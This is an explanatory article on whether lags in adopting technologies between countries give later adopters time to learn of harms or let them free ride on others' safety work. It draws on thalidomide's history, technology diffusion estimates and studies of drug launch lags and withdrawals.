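# Do adoption lags between countries create safety learning windows or regulatory free riding?

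## What is a safety learning window, and what would count as free riding?

A medicine can go on sale in one country years before doctors across the border may prescribe it, and cars, aircraft and power stations became common in some countries decades before others. The first countries to adopt a technology are also the first to discover its problems. Countries that adopt it later can, in principle, learn from those problems and avoid the same accidents. But they may also be relying on safety work that other countries paid for, or they may receive the product without protections that buyers elsewhere normally get. Governments now face the same uncertainty over artificial intelligence (AI), especially *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

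### The terms

Economists who study the spread of technology estimate an *adoption lag*, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Suppose an engineer invents a machine in 1900, and firms begin using it in country A in 1910 and in country B in 1950. The adoption lags are 10 and 50 years. The *between-country lag*, the time between the two adoptions, is 40 years. People in B have only those 40 years to learn from A's experience before adopting the machine, because A had no experience with it before 1910.

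A technology can arrive in a country before many people there use it. *Intensity of use* is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to advanced economies. A *usage lag* measures that gap in years. If a country has as many telephones per person today as the leading country had in 1990, its usage lag is the time since 1990. Intensity matters for safety because a harm that affects one user in ten thousand will probably go unnoticed while only a few hundred people use the product.

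*Incident evidence* is information about harm or near-harm from real use rather than laboratory tests. A *safety learning window* is the time left in the adoption lag between countries after somebody has detected a harm, reported it abroad and acted on the report.

In economics, free riding means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it. A country engages in *informational free riding* when it waits for others to take the risk and produce the evidence, and produces none itself. *Regulatory free riding* means benefiting from other countries' safety regulation without sharing its cost. Both differ from *regulatory reliance*, in which one authority gives weight to another's assessment of a product or simply accepts it. Two regulators who divide the assessments between them and accept each other's results rely on one another, but neither is free riding, because both contribute.

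A product may be sold abroad with or without the safeguards it has at home. *De-contenting* is the car industry's term for selling a model in some markets with equipment removed; here it refers to safety equipment. In the *Brussels effect*, by contrast, EU rules spread beyond the EU because other states copy them or because firms find it simpler to apply them everywhere.

A country can learn, free ride and lose safeguards all at once, because each is judged separately. A latecomer has learned if its officials or buyers refused, restricted or relabeled a product because of something that happened abroad. Free riding depends on who bore the cost of the evidence, and the loss of safeguards depends on the product as sold. For example, a government might ban a pesticide after reading of poisonings elsewhere, pay for no testing of its own, and then let in a substitute without the child-proof cap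 that the manufacturer fits at home. That government would have learned and ridden free, while leaving its farmers' children with a less safe bottle.

### The arithmetic of a window

The accounting used throughout is a device of this reference and not an established formula:

W = L − (D + T + R)

L is the lag between the two countries. D is the time from the first country's launch until somebody there detects the harm, T is the time the news takes to reach the later country, and R is the time the later country needs to act on it. A window exists only if W = L − (D + T + R) is positive.

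D, T and R add up to the time from the first launch to the day the later country acts, and L is the time from the same launch to the day the product arrives there. W is therefore the time from the country's action to the product's arrival. If W is plus two years, the authorities could have been ready two years before the product came. If it is minus two years, people used the product for two years before the authorities protected them. A product has a separate W for each of its harms, since some harms take much longer to notice than others.

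D is the hardest term to shorten. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* attributes the discovery of thalidomide's effect on unborn children to how striking it was. Babies without limbs had been almost unheard of, and doctors suddenly saw several. The article contrasts this with diethylstilboestrol, a hormone drug. The mother of a young woman with a rare vaginal tumour suggested that the cause might be the diethylstilboestrol she had taken in pregnancy two decades earlier. Few lags between countries in medicine would be long enough for a D of twenty years.

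### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in October 1957, according to the Federal Court of Canada in *Celgene Inc. v. The Minister of Health* (2012). The company promoted it as completely safe. People took it for sleeplessness, and thousands of pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that the drug injured some 5,000 West German children and at least 10,000 worldwide, and that West Germany had no effective drug law or oversight.

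In September 1960 the American firm Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a month before. Her supervisors gave it to a newcomer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey explained that approval was then automatic unless the agency objected within sixty days.

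If nobody had objected, Americans could have bought thalidomide from about November 1960, some three years after West Germans could, so L would have been about three years. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late November 1961, after doctors had linked it to the birth defects. That was a little over four years after its West German launch, so D was about four years. W would have been about minus one year, meaning that the drug would have been sold to pregnant women in the United States for about a year before the warning came.

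Canada offers a real counterpart to that estimate. Merrell filed there on 8 September 1960 and received approval on 22 November, according to The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today*, and the drug reached drugstores on 1 April 1961. Officials learned of the birth defects within days of the West German withdrawal. *The Canadian Tragedy*, by the Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada (TVAC), dates the Canadian withdrawal to 2 March 1962, three months after the West German one. The health minister defended the delay by calling the early reports "sketchy". Some pharmacies still had the drug in mid-May, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*, which counts more than 100 affected Canadian children.

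Thalidomide sales in Japan began in 1958 and ended in September 1962, ten months after the European withdrawals. In *Proceedings of the International Symposium on Thalidomide Embryopathy in Tokyo, 2015* (2017), published by Japan's National Center for Global Health and Medicine, the physician Ryoji Kayamori counts 309 Japanese victims and estimates that prompt action might have spared 50 or more.

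The table works these cases out in months from the beginning of October 1957, and treats a delay of a few days as zero.

| Country and harm | L | D | T | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if approved in sixty days: birth defects | 37 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −13 |
| United States, if approved in sixty days: nerve damage | 37 | 27 at most | 13 at least | 0 | −3 |
| Canada: birth defects | 42 | 50 | 0 | 3 | −11 |
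| Japan: birth defects | 3 to 15 | 50 | 10 with R | (see T) | −57 to −45 |

The zeros under R for the United States are optimistic. Kelsey remembered withdrawing an approved drug as "quite a tedious procedure", so a problem that surfaced just after approval was much harder to deal with than one that surfaced just before. Canada's three months are probably a better estimate of what would have happened.

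### What Kelsey knew, and when

The FDA's first objections to thalidomide were to the evidence Merrell submitted and had nothing to do with foreign experience. Kelsey had no reports of deformed babies at the time, though popular accounts sometimes suggest that such reports led her to keep the drug out. Merrell's clinical reports, perhaps thirty of them, were mostly closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA's chemist, who read German, found mistakes in the company's translations, and its pharmacologist wondered whether animals tolerated huge doses only because they absorbed so little of the drug. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how the FDA also rejected a second set of material from Merrell before any foreign warning had arrived.

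The foreign report that did matter was about nerve damage. In the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960, Dr. Leslie Florence described painful tingling in the arms and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. Kelsey read the letter in late January or early February 1961 because the journal arrived late, perhaps due to a mail strike. European doctors had suspected this effect since 1959, and it was the main reason West Germany had made the drug prescription-only, but none of this had reached the FDA. If the drug had gone on sale in November 1960, the letter would have reached Kelsey about three months too late. The slow term was therefore T for the nerve damage, whereas it was D for the birth defects.

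Kelsey immediately wrote to Merrell asking for more proof of safety. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, travelled to Europe and came back suggesting that poor diet might be the cause. The FDA was unimpressed and had the company question its American investigators who had used the drug for long periods, which turned up several cases of nerve damage. The FDA then asked about pregnancy, inferring a possible risk from the nerve damage and from other drugs that adults tolerated and newborns did not. A pill that could damage an adult's nerves in three or four months might do something worse to a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. In September 1961, Murray answered that any problem would have shown up already, given how widely people used the drug. His argument relied on years of foreign sales as proof of safety, so it fails whenever D is longer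 than those years.

On 30 November 1961 Murray telephoned with the news from Germany. Kelsey was, by her own admission, "very surprised".

The American window opened because Kelsey lengthened the between-country lag, L, first by insisting on ordinary standards of proof and then by following up a nerve complaint. The lag depends partly on markets and distance, but where a country has a regulator, it is also a policy choice. For thalidomide in the United States, it lasted almost 41 years, until the FDA approved the drug in July 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA required a tightly restricted distribution system to prevent the birth defects that officials by then knew the drug could cause.

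The lag was less complete than that figure implies. While its application was pending, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Kelsey recalled about seventeen affected births in the United States, about half of them to mothers who had obtained the drug overseas. Merrell did not report its recall complete until July 1962, almost eight months after the telephone call. For the formula, adoption begins when people start taking the pills. Canadian doctors had samples from late 1959, and counting from then lowers Canada's W to below minus two years.

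### Was the United States free riding?

Americans got the decisive evidence against thalidomide from injuries in other countries, without having to produce it. This falls well short of informational free riding, though, because Kelsey was not waiting for West German mothers' use of the drug to show whether it was safe. The FDA paid three specialists to review the application, asked the company for trials, and found American cases of nerve damage through its own enquiries. Regulatory free riding hardly applies, since West Germany had so little drug regulation to rely on.

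The Canadian case shows that free riding can also be the safer choice. TVAC complains that Canadian officials accepted the same information that the FDA had found insufficient. Waiting for the FDA's decision would have kept thalidomide out of Canadian pharmacies. It would also have been regulatory reliance and, if Canada paid nothing towards the FDA's work, regulatory free riding.

Even a country that does not adopt a product can supply evidence about it by serving as a comparison. Sydney University Press's account of the epidemic notes that West Germany had thousands of deformed babies and East Germany had none, which suggests that the cause was something consumed only in West Germany. The United States nearly provided a similar comparison. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, asked American medical centres whether they had seen a rise in the deformities, and only Cincinnati,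 Merrell's home city, reported any. But Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he concluded that it could not explain the difference between the two countries. With correct information about who was taking the drug, the same replies would have pointed towards thalidomide, and D might have been shorter.

Kelsey believed that European firms had added a warning about nerve damage to thalidomide's label before Merrell applied, yet Merrell's application did not plainly disclose the problem. Americans nearly received the drug without a warning that European patients already had. The failure to disclose may have mattered even more for the birth defects. *The Thalidomide Catastrophe*, a book by three campaigners that The Conversation summarises, reports that a doctor working at Grünenthal heard of babies with birth defects in 1959. If that report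 had counted as detection and gone abroad at once, W for a promptly approved American drug would have been positive, by at least ten months.

### The price of a longer lag

The United States passed its 1962 drug law because of thalidomide, but Wardell and Lasagna point out in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the law's requirements would not have prevented a disaster of that kind. The old law had been enough to keep the drug off the American market, given a reviewer who used it. The new law lengthened the wait for medicines in general. The average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty in 1967, according to *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group hostile to the FDA's powers.

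The essay argues that the victims of delay are invisible, because patients who die waiting for a drug seldom know it exists, while an official who approves a bad one will face newspapers and congressional hearings. One example is misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. Such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the FDA took nine and a half months to review the application, which was quick by its standards. We can't tell from the toll alone how many of those people misoprostol would have saved, because that depends on how many at-risk patients would have taken it. But L was also longer for the people it would have saved, and there was no disaster abroad to learn from.

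## How long have countries waited for new technologies?

If the FDA had approved thalidomide on schedule, Americans could have bought it about three years after West Germans. That is a very short wait by historical standards, since steamships, telephones and cars took decades to spread from the first countries to the last. Economists have estimated when these technologies arrived in well over a hundred countries. They seldom have a record of a country's first telephone or car, so they infer the date from how use grew afterwards.

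### Dating an arrival from a growth curve

Use of a new technology typically grows very fast at first and then settles down to a steadier pace. If the number of telephones in a country was still shooting up in 1950, they had probably arrived not long before. If growth had already slowed, people there had probably had telephones for decades. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, built a method on this difference, and later researchers have kept its core. In simplified form the equation is

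y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − v − A)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, such as the number of cars on the road or the electricity generated. The year of invention is v and the adoption lag is A, so t − v − A is the number of years since the technology arrived. The term b₂t represents long-run growth at a constant rate. The last term represents the burst of growth that follows arrival, and b₃ sets its size. Comin and Hobijn explain the burst by treating a technology as a succession of versions, in which the first few add a great deal to what people can do and much later ones add very little.

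The burst fades at a known rate, because the last term grows by b₃/5 a year five years after arrival and by b₃/50 a year after fifty years. A researcher who knows b₂ and b₃ can therefore estimate the time since arrival from the bend in the curve.

If the technology arrives ten years later, A rises by ten and the curve shifts about ten years to the right. The country then reaches each level of use about ten years later than it otherwise would. Lowering b₁ represents less intensive use and shifts the whole curve down, so use stays below that of other countries however long people have had the technology.

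The full versions of the equation also allow for income, because richer countries demand more of most technologies and pay higher wages to the people who work with them. Comin and Hobijn estimate b₂ and b₃ from American data, which they trust most, and assume that both are the same everywhere, so only A and b₁ differ between countries.

In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) use the tonnage of steam and motor merchant ships to estimate when these ships arrived in each country. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, they date the arrival to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan had more tonnage than Argentina for the size of its economy, but the method gives Japan the later date because its curve was steeper. The equation fits Japan poorly because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole Japanese merchant fleet,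 and a smooth curve cannot follow such a sudden drop.

In this example, the adoption lag is 25 years for the United States and 171 years for Nigeria. The between-country lag, L, is the difference, 146 years. The subtraction cancels the year of invention, so L does not depend on which patent or prototype the researchers count as the invention.

### Two centuries of estimates

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. In the 2008 draft, where the average was 47 years, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years after another. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet or postwar globalization. Passenger aviation reached sub-Saharan Africa 22 years later than the average country, and the telegraph 30 years later. For the most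 recent technologies in the data, the difference was one or two years.

Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that the adoption lags of poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries while their intensity of use had diverged. The prepublication version (Comin and Mestieri 2017) gives details for 25 technologies and 139 countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 0.8% shorter in 17 rich countries (labeled "Western", though they include Japan) and about 1.1% shorter elsewhere. Intensity of use outside the rich group, relative to that group, fell by 0.5% a year. On the fitted line, it was about 55% of the rich group's level for a technology invented in 1820 and about 26% for one invented in 1973.

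The most recent estimates come from Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, used the same approach for 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric vehicles, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. They estimated that the average adoption lag was 41 years and that intensity of use in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced economies.

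That 53% is probably too high for developing economies. It comes from the mean of all 1,275 estimates, and 347 of these are for advanced economies, which average 100% by construction. If the other 928 estimates account for the entire shortfall, developing economies are at about 43%. Fink and colleagues get 44% for them in one of their regressions. Comin and Mestieri's headline figure, 47%, is the same kind of average.

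### From adoption lags to between-country lags

Latecomers can learn only during L, which is shorter than the average adoption lag of 41 years might suggest. Subtracting an early adopter's lag from a late adopter's gives a rough estimate of L. The table does this with the 10th and 90th percentiles of Fink and colleagues' estimates. A country at the 10th percentile adopted earlier than about nine-tenths of the others, and one at the 90th adopted later than about nine-tenths.

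| Technology (year of invention) | Countries | Mean adoption lag | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Gap, 10th to 90th | Mean intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (1885) | 60 | 39 | 12 | 34 | 66 | 54 | 24% |
| PCs (1973) | 63 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 6 | 50% |
| Internet (1983) | 43 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 44% |
| 3G (2001) | 43 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 98% |
| 4G (2009) | 32 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 135% |

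Lags are in years. The intensity figures are relative to advanced economies, but the averages include those economies, so for cars, PCs and the internet they understate how far behind developing economies are.

The gap between early and late adopters is more than half a century for cars and five to eight years for the digital technologies. The mean adoption lag is a poor guide to this gap. The internet reached the first countries almost at once, while PCs took eleven years, so the internet's mean lag is less than half that of PCs even though its gap is slightly longer. Electric vehicles are an extreme case, with a mean lag of 37 years, counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but only two years between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A late adopter could observe decades of electric vehicle development abroad but very little use.

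The length of the wait also depends on which countries are compared. The median country got cars 22 years after the country at the 10th percentile, but the gap was only three years for PCs and four for 4G. Most countries therefore waited less time than the gaps in the table.

### Weak points in the data

Fink and colleagues kept only 1,275 of their 2,233 estimates (57%). They discarded those that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention or were too imprecise to be statistically significant. They kept 63 of 64 estimates for PCs and 43 of 45 for the internet, but only 60 of 121 for cars, 32 of 54 for 4G, and 23 of 110 for 2G.

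The missing countries are unlikely to be typical. Comin and Hobijn could not use about a third of their own estimates. Some countries' data were too noisy to show the bend in the curve, and other countries' records began long after the technology arrived. In some African countries, decolonization or civil war had bent the curve the wrong way. They thought the missing data made poor countries' lags look shorter than they were, so the true gap between early and late countries is probably wider than the table suggests, at least for older technologies. For PCs and the internet, only 64 and 45 countries had usable records to begin with.

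The ten-year tolerance also suits steamships better than mobile networks. An error of ten years would be twice the gap for 4G. Comin and Mestieri narrowed the tolerance from 20 years for a technology invented in 1800 to five years for one invented in 2000, but even five years is as long as the 4G gap. The 10th percentile for 4G is minus one, which would mean that some countries had 4G a year before its commercial launch in Norway, the event that Fink and colleagues use as its invention. The 4G figures are good evidence that the lag was a few years and not decades, but they can't support a more precise estimate.

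The estimates for some old technologies look suspicious for another reason. The median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of the adoption lag are all 69 years for tractors and all 51 years for fertilizer, which puts the arrival of both in 1961. Half the world is unlikely to have taken up tractors and fertilizer in the same year. A more likely explanation is that international farm statistics begin in 1961 and the method dates arrival to the start of the records. The narrow gaps for these two technologies, seven and six years, should not count as evidence that farmers everywhere got them at about the same time.

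Adoption lags for the mobile networks are also measured from a later stage, the first commercial launch, whereas the cellphone's lag is measured from the first call on a portable handset in 1973 and solar power's from a laboratory cell in 1954. Some of the fall in adoption lags therefore comes from the choice of starting point. L is unaffected, because the starting point cancels out.

The abstract of the WIPO paper gives an adoption lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, which does not match the paper's own estimates. The only technologies it covers from that period are 3G and 4G, and their lags average about five years, a third of the abstract's figure. The abstract may be describing all technologies invented since 1950, whose lags average between 16 and 17 years.

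Fink and colleagues also report that advanced economies have started to pull ahead again, but the data are too weak to settle the question. Among technologies invented after 1990, adoption lags fell by 7.0% per year of invention in advanced economies and by 5.4% in developing ones, reversing the earlier convergence. The figure for advanced economies rests on 12 observations from three generations of mobile network, and Fink and colleagues advise caution. Its standard error is 3.5 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the groups. The regression also uses the logarithm of the lag, which is undefined for lags of zero or less. That appears to be why it includes only 12 of their 15 estimates for advanced economies, and if so, it leaves out the fastest adopters.

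The broad categories may matter most for learning about safety. The estimates cover "cars" and "PCs", and the model assumes that a country stays the same number of years behind on every new version of a technology. A particular car or drug may arrive much sooner than that, or never. Thalidomide's three-year lag would not appear in a series on all medicines. Official dates can also miss informal adoption. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) notes that Argentina and Pakistan took up genetically modified crops informally before the recorded start, much as Merrell's free tablets reached American patients before any approval.

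### Years behind in use

Usage lags can be calculated without the equation. A country's usage lag is the number of years since the United States last used as little of a technology per person. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) calculated these lags for ten technologies in *World Technology Usage Lags*. Where a country's level of use fell between two American observations, they drew a straight line between the two to estimate the date. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many PCs per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The method needs a long series of records only for the United States.

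The average usage lag for cars in 1990 was 66 years. In 70 of the 112 countries with data, people had no more cars per head than Americans had in 1908. In 2002, the average lag was 18 years for PCs and nine years for the internet.

A young technology can't have a long usage lag, so these numbers don't by themselves show that latecomers are catching up. Comin and colleagues raised this problem, and dividing each lag by the technology's age gives a rough correction. In 1990 cars were 105 years old and the average country was 66 years behind, or 63% of their age. In 2002 PCs were 29 years old and the average country was 18 years behind, or 62%. By this measure, the average country was about as far behind the United States in using PCs as it had been in using cars. The internet's lag was smaller, at 47% of its age.

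The method gives no usage lag for countries that are ahead of the United States. For cellphones, 32 of 145 countries had higher use than the United States in 2002.

Countries that lag in one technology also tend to lag in others. The average correlation between usage lags for different technologies was 0.79, and the countries furthest behind in electricity in 1950 tended to be furthest behind in PCs in 2002. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found the same stability in countries' rankings across about 115 technologies. If the same countries usually adopt first, they also usually discover the harms first, and the same late adopters get the chance to learn from them.

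For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues find that the intensity gap has nearly closed for 3G, at 98% of the level in advanced economies, and reversed for 4G, at 135%. They count people living within range of a network, many of whom may not have a phone or be able to pay for data. Coverage can also be very unequal when a network is new. According to WIPO, 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

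### How much learning fits into a shorter lag

Doctors took about fifty months to establish thalidomide's effect on unborn children, and Japan took another ten months to end sales. If a new technology had the same delays, a country would need an L of more than five years to have any time to spare, even with W at zero. The gap for 4G is only five years, while the gap for cars would leave almost half a century to spare. A harm that takes two decades to appear, as diethylstilboestrol's did, would come to light within the gap for cars but long after the gap for every digital technology in the table had ended. Generative AI leaves even less time, since according to WIPO it had users in virtually every country within days.

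Governments have some control over the lag, as Kelsey's handling of thalidomide showed, and over how fast use grows once a technology arrives. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80% of US cotton land. South Africa reached the same share in five, partly because of its streamlined approvals. Faster adoption leaves farmers and officials less time to notice a problem before most of the crop depends on the new seed.

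Where use does stay low, it can partly make up for a short lag. Some harms, such as traffic congestion, grow with the number of users. A country with as many cars per person as the United States had in 1908 could study what later happened on American roads, even if the first cars had reached both countries in the same year. Its usage lag would be more useful to its planners than L. Thalidomide was different because it could injure the child of the first woman who took it. Low use meant fewer injured children, but it gave individual patients no warning.

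Rare harms are also hard to detect in a country where few people use a product. Even years after the product arrives, officials there may need reports from abroad to recognize such a harm, and they will have few cases of their own to share.

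## Did later countries get safer medicines and medical devices?

Medicines offer a nearly direct test of whether waiting makes a country safer, because regulators record when each drug went on sale and receive doctors' reports of suspected side effects. The United States is a useful case because it changed from a late adopter to an early one. In the 1970s and 1980s, firms usually launched new drugs abroad first, and the United States got them 27.7 months after Britain, a delay that critics called the "drug lag". *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) reports that firms launched 44 new drugs in the United States first between 1982 and 1992, and 156 between 1993 and 2003. American patients in the 1990s were therefore taking some drugs that Europeans had used for years and others that nobody had used outside a clinical trial.

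### Years of use abroad, side effects at home

In *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (2013), Olson, an economist at Tulane University, studied the new drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004. For each drug, she counted the reports of serious adverse reactions that the FDA received in the drug's first two years on the American market, with separate counts for hospitalizations and deaths. She measured launch lag as the time from a drug's first launch anywhere to its American approval, so drugs launched first in the United States had a lag of zero. Firms had launched 228 of the drugs abroad first, 149 of them in the European Union.

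A drug may draw more reports because more people take it or because its users are sicker. Olson controlled for how widely Americans used each drug, which disease it treated, patients' age and sex, whether the FDA rated it a therapeutic advance, whether its label carried a boxed warning (the FDA's strongest), and how long testing and review had taken. After these adjustments, drugs with longer launch lags had fewer serious reactions after approval.

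Longer trials would be a poor substitute for those years of foreign use. Trials seldom enroll enough people to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand, and they often leave out children, the elderly and people who take several medicines at once.

In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang (2008) studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002, which drew an average of 60 serious reports a year each. A drug that arrived 12 months after its first launch elsewhere drew about 20 fewer reports a year than a similar drug launched in the United States first. Their model uses the logarithm of the lag, so each further year of delay is associated with a smaller drop in reports. If they added a month to every lag, as researchers often do because zero has no logarithm, a three-year lag would be associated with about 28 fewer reports a year.

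These are counts of reports, though, and doctors choose what to report. The FDA designed its reporting system mainly to pick up unexpected reactions. After a drug has been on sale in Europe for five years, its label lists most of its side effects, so an American doctor who sees one may not report it. Some of the 20 missing reports could be reactions that happened but went unreported. The rest would be reactions that doctors avoided because the label warned them, but the data cannot separate the two.

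Another limit of Olson's data is that they cover only drugs the FDA approved. This makes the benefit of waiting look smaller than it was, because the data leave out drugs that injured Europeans and never reached the United States. Olson cites a comparison by Abraham and Davis of safety withdrawals in Britain and the United States from 1971 to 1992, which found that American regulation had delayed or prevented the approval of risky drugs that British patients received.

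Japan, where drugs often arrive late, shows the same pattern. *Analysis of pharmaceutical safety-related regulatory actions in Japan* (Yamada and colleagues, 2010) examined 135 drugs approved there from 2000 to 2005 and counted the safety instructions and emergency notices the regulator issued in each drug's first three years. Drugs with longer launch lags had fewer of these actions, while the number of patients in the trials made no significant difference. Drugs whose makers relied on a "bridging strategy", in which a small local study connects foreign trial results to Japanese patients, had more. Yamada and colleagues suggested that Japan may have been "free-riding" on other countries' safety data, and that "a population that enjoys first-in-class drugs probably has to bear the risks."

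### Why drugs launched first in the United States looked safer

Olson found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer reported serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, after controlling for the length of the lag. If foreign experience protected American patients, drugs without it should have had more. The coefficient was −0.54 for drugs the FDA considered routine and −0.53 for those it considered novel. If these are on a logarithmic scale, as in most models of counts, they correspond to roughly 40% fewer reports. The standard errors are over 0.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 10% to about 60%.

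A surplus of routine drugs launched first in the United States, such as the fifth version of an established blood-pressure pill, does not explain the association. Olson found that more novel drugs than routine ones launched there first, and that the association held within each group.

A subtler kind of selection probably affects Olson's results. A firm knows more about its drug than any regulator does, and it decides where to sell first. The FDA usually asked for two large controlled trials, and American patients are quick to sue, so a firm with a doubtful drug had reasons to launch elsewhere first. A firm with strong evidence could go straight to the largest and most profitable market. The country of first launch would then be linked to differences between drugs that Olson's controls could not capture. She offers this as a possible explanation, but her data don't measure the quality of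 applications.

Waiting can reduce harm even when the drugs that arrive late are more harmful than those that arrive early. Suppose drug A would cause 40 serious reactions among its first American users and drug B would cause 80. A firm launches A in the United States and B in Europe. Over the next year, European doctors learn not to give B to patients with weak kidneys. When B then reaches the United States, it causes 60 reactions there, which is 20 fewer than it would have caused without the wait but still 20 more than A.

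Grabowski and Wang also tried a yes-or-no variable for whether a drug had launched abroad first, and it had no significant effect. The example suggests this is because the variable combines two opposing effects, the benefit of waiting and the greater risk of the drugs that firms launch abroad first. Olson could separate them only because she included both the length of the lag and the place of first launch in one model.

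Lags are not random either. Firms may be slow to bring a minor drug to the United States for reasons that also affect how many side effects doctors report. When Olson replaced the actual lags with lags predicted from other characteristics, the estimates became less precise. The evidence for a learning effect is fairly good, since the effect appears in two countries and several sets of drugs, but no study has randomized launch dates.

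### Withdrawn in one country, on sale in another

The American and Japanese regulators had the staff to follow foreign evidence, and companies were anxious to sell in both countries. The record of drug withdrawals covers many more countries but is much patchier. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists and medical literature for medicines that firms or authorities had withdrawn because of harm. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide. Another 179 were withdrawn in just one country, and the remaining 240 in two or more.

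Their dates allow a rough estimate of how often a late adopter could have heard of the danger in time. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the reaction was four years, and a quarter of the drugs had a report within one year. The old American lag behind Britain, 27.7 months, falls between those two points. A country with that lag would have seen a report before launch for between a quarter and half of these drugs, and for the others W would have been negative. Waiting for another country to withdraw the drug would have worked even less often, because the first withdrawal anywhere came a median of ten years after launch, and three-quarters of the drugs went at least three years before any country withdrew them.

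By the 1990s, the United States had almost no time to learn from other countries' experience with a drug before its own launch. The median launch lag in Grabowski and Wang's sample was three months for routine drugs and zero for novel ones.

Onakpoya and colleagues found significantly fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than on any other continent. The table gives their figures, which leave out the 43 worldwide withdrawals.

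| Continent | Countries | Products withdrawn | Products per country | Products per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 63 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Asia | 46 | 150 | 3.26 | 0.03 |
| Australasia and Oceania | 11 | 32 | 2.91 | 1.07 |
| Europe | 50 | 309 | 6.18 | 0.42 |
| North America | 23 | 134 | 5.83 | 0.25 |
| South America | 12 | 65 | 5.42 | 0.17 |

This crude measure divides the number of products withdrawn anywhere on a continent by the number of countries there, so it doesn't show how many products a typical country withdrew. Africa and South America withdrew almost the same number of products, and Africa's rate is lower mainly because it has more than four times as many countries. Asia had fewer withdrawals per person than Africa.

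The data also don't show where each drug was on sale. Some of the 179 products that only one country withdrew may have been sold in few other countries, so few others could have withdrawn them.

Other evidence does point to weaker protection in Africa. The delay between the first report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal was usually longer there than in Europe or North America. According to the World Health Organization, only 4% of African countries had even a moderately developed system for monitoring drug safety, and 39% lacked adequate regulatory capacity. Many African regulators license imported drugs based on assessments made elsewhere, and they may have nobody in place to pick up later warnings.

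For decades, countries disagreed about whether to withdraw metamizole, a painkiller also known as dipyrone. It can cause agranulocytosis, a collapse in the white blood cells that fight infection. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) dates the first recorded death to 1952. Norway and Sweden were the first countries to withdraw the drug, in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India acted in 2013, 61 years after the first recorded death and 39 years after the Nordic withdrawals. Other countries kept it on sale and changed the label.

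India's delay plainly came from R, the time needed to act, because anyone could have read about the Nordic decisions in the 1970s. But some of the countries that kept metamizole may have weighed the evidence and disagreed. Sweden reached opposite conclusions about the drug within four years. Researchers have reported, though this is disputed, that the reaction is more common in some countries than in others. Metamizole may also be cheaper than the alternatives, so banning it in a poor country may leave some patients without a painkiller.

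A count of withdrawals probably understates learning, since a government can also restrict a drug or add a warning. Britain and the United States both responded to evidence that troglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused fatal liver damage. Britain withdrew it, while the United States at first asked doctors to monitor patients' livers more closely. It is harder to defend leaving the 16 products in the 2015 paper on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them, because all 16 had been linked to deaths.

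### Medical devices

Medical devices usually went on sale in Europe before they did in the United States. To sell a device in the EU, a manufacturer needed a CE mark, a certificate from a private company called a notified body. The notified body checked that the device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA required clinical trials for the riskiest devices, but for most others the manufacturer only had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

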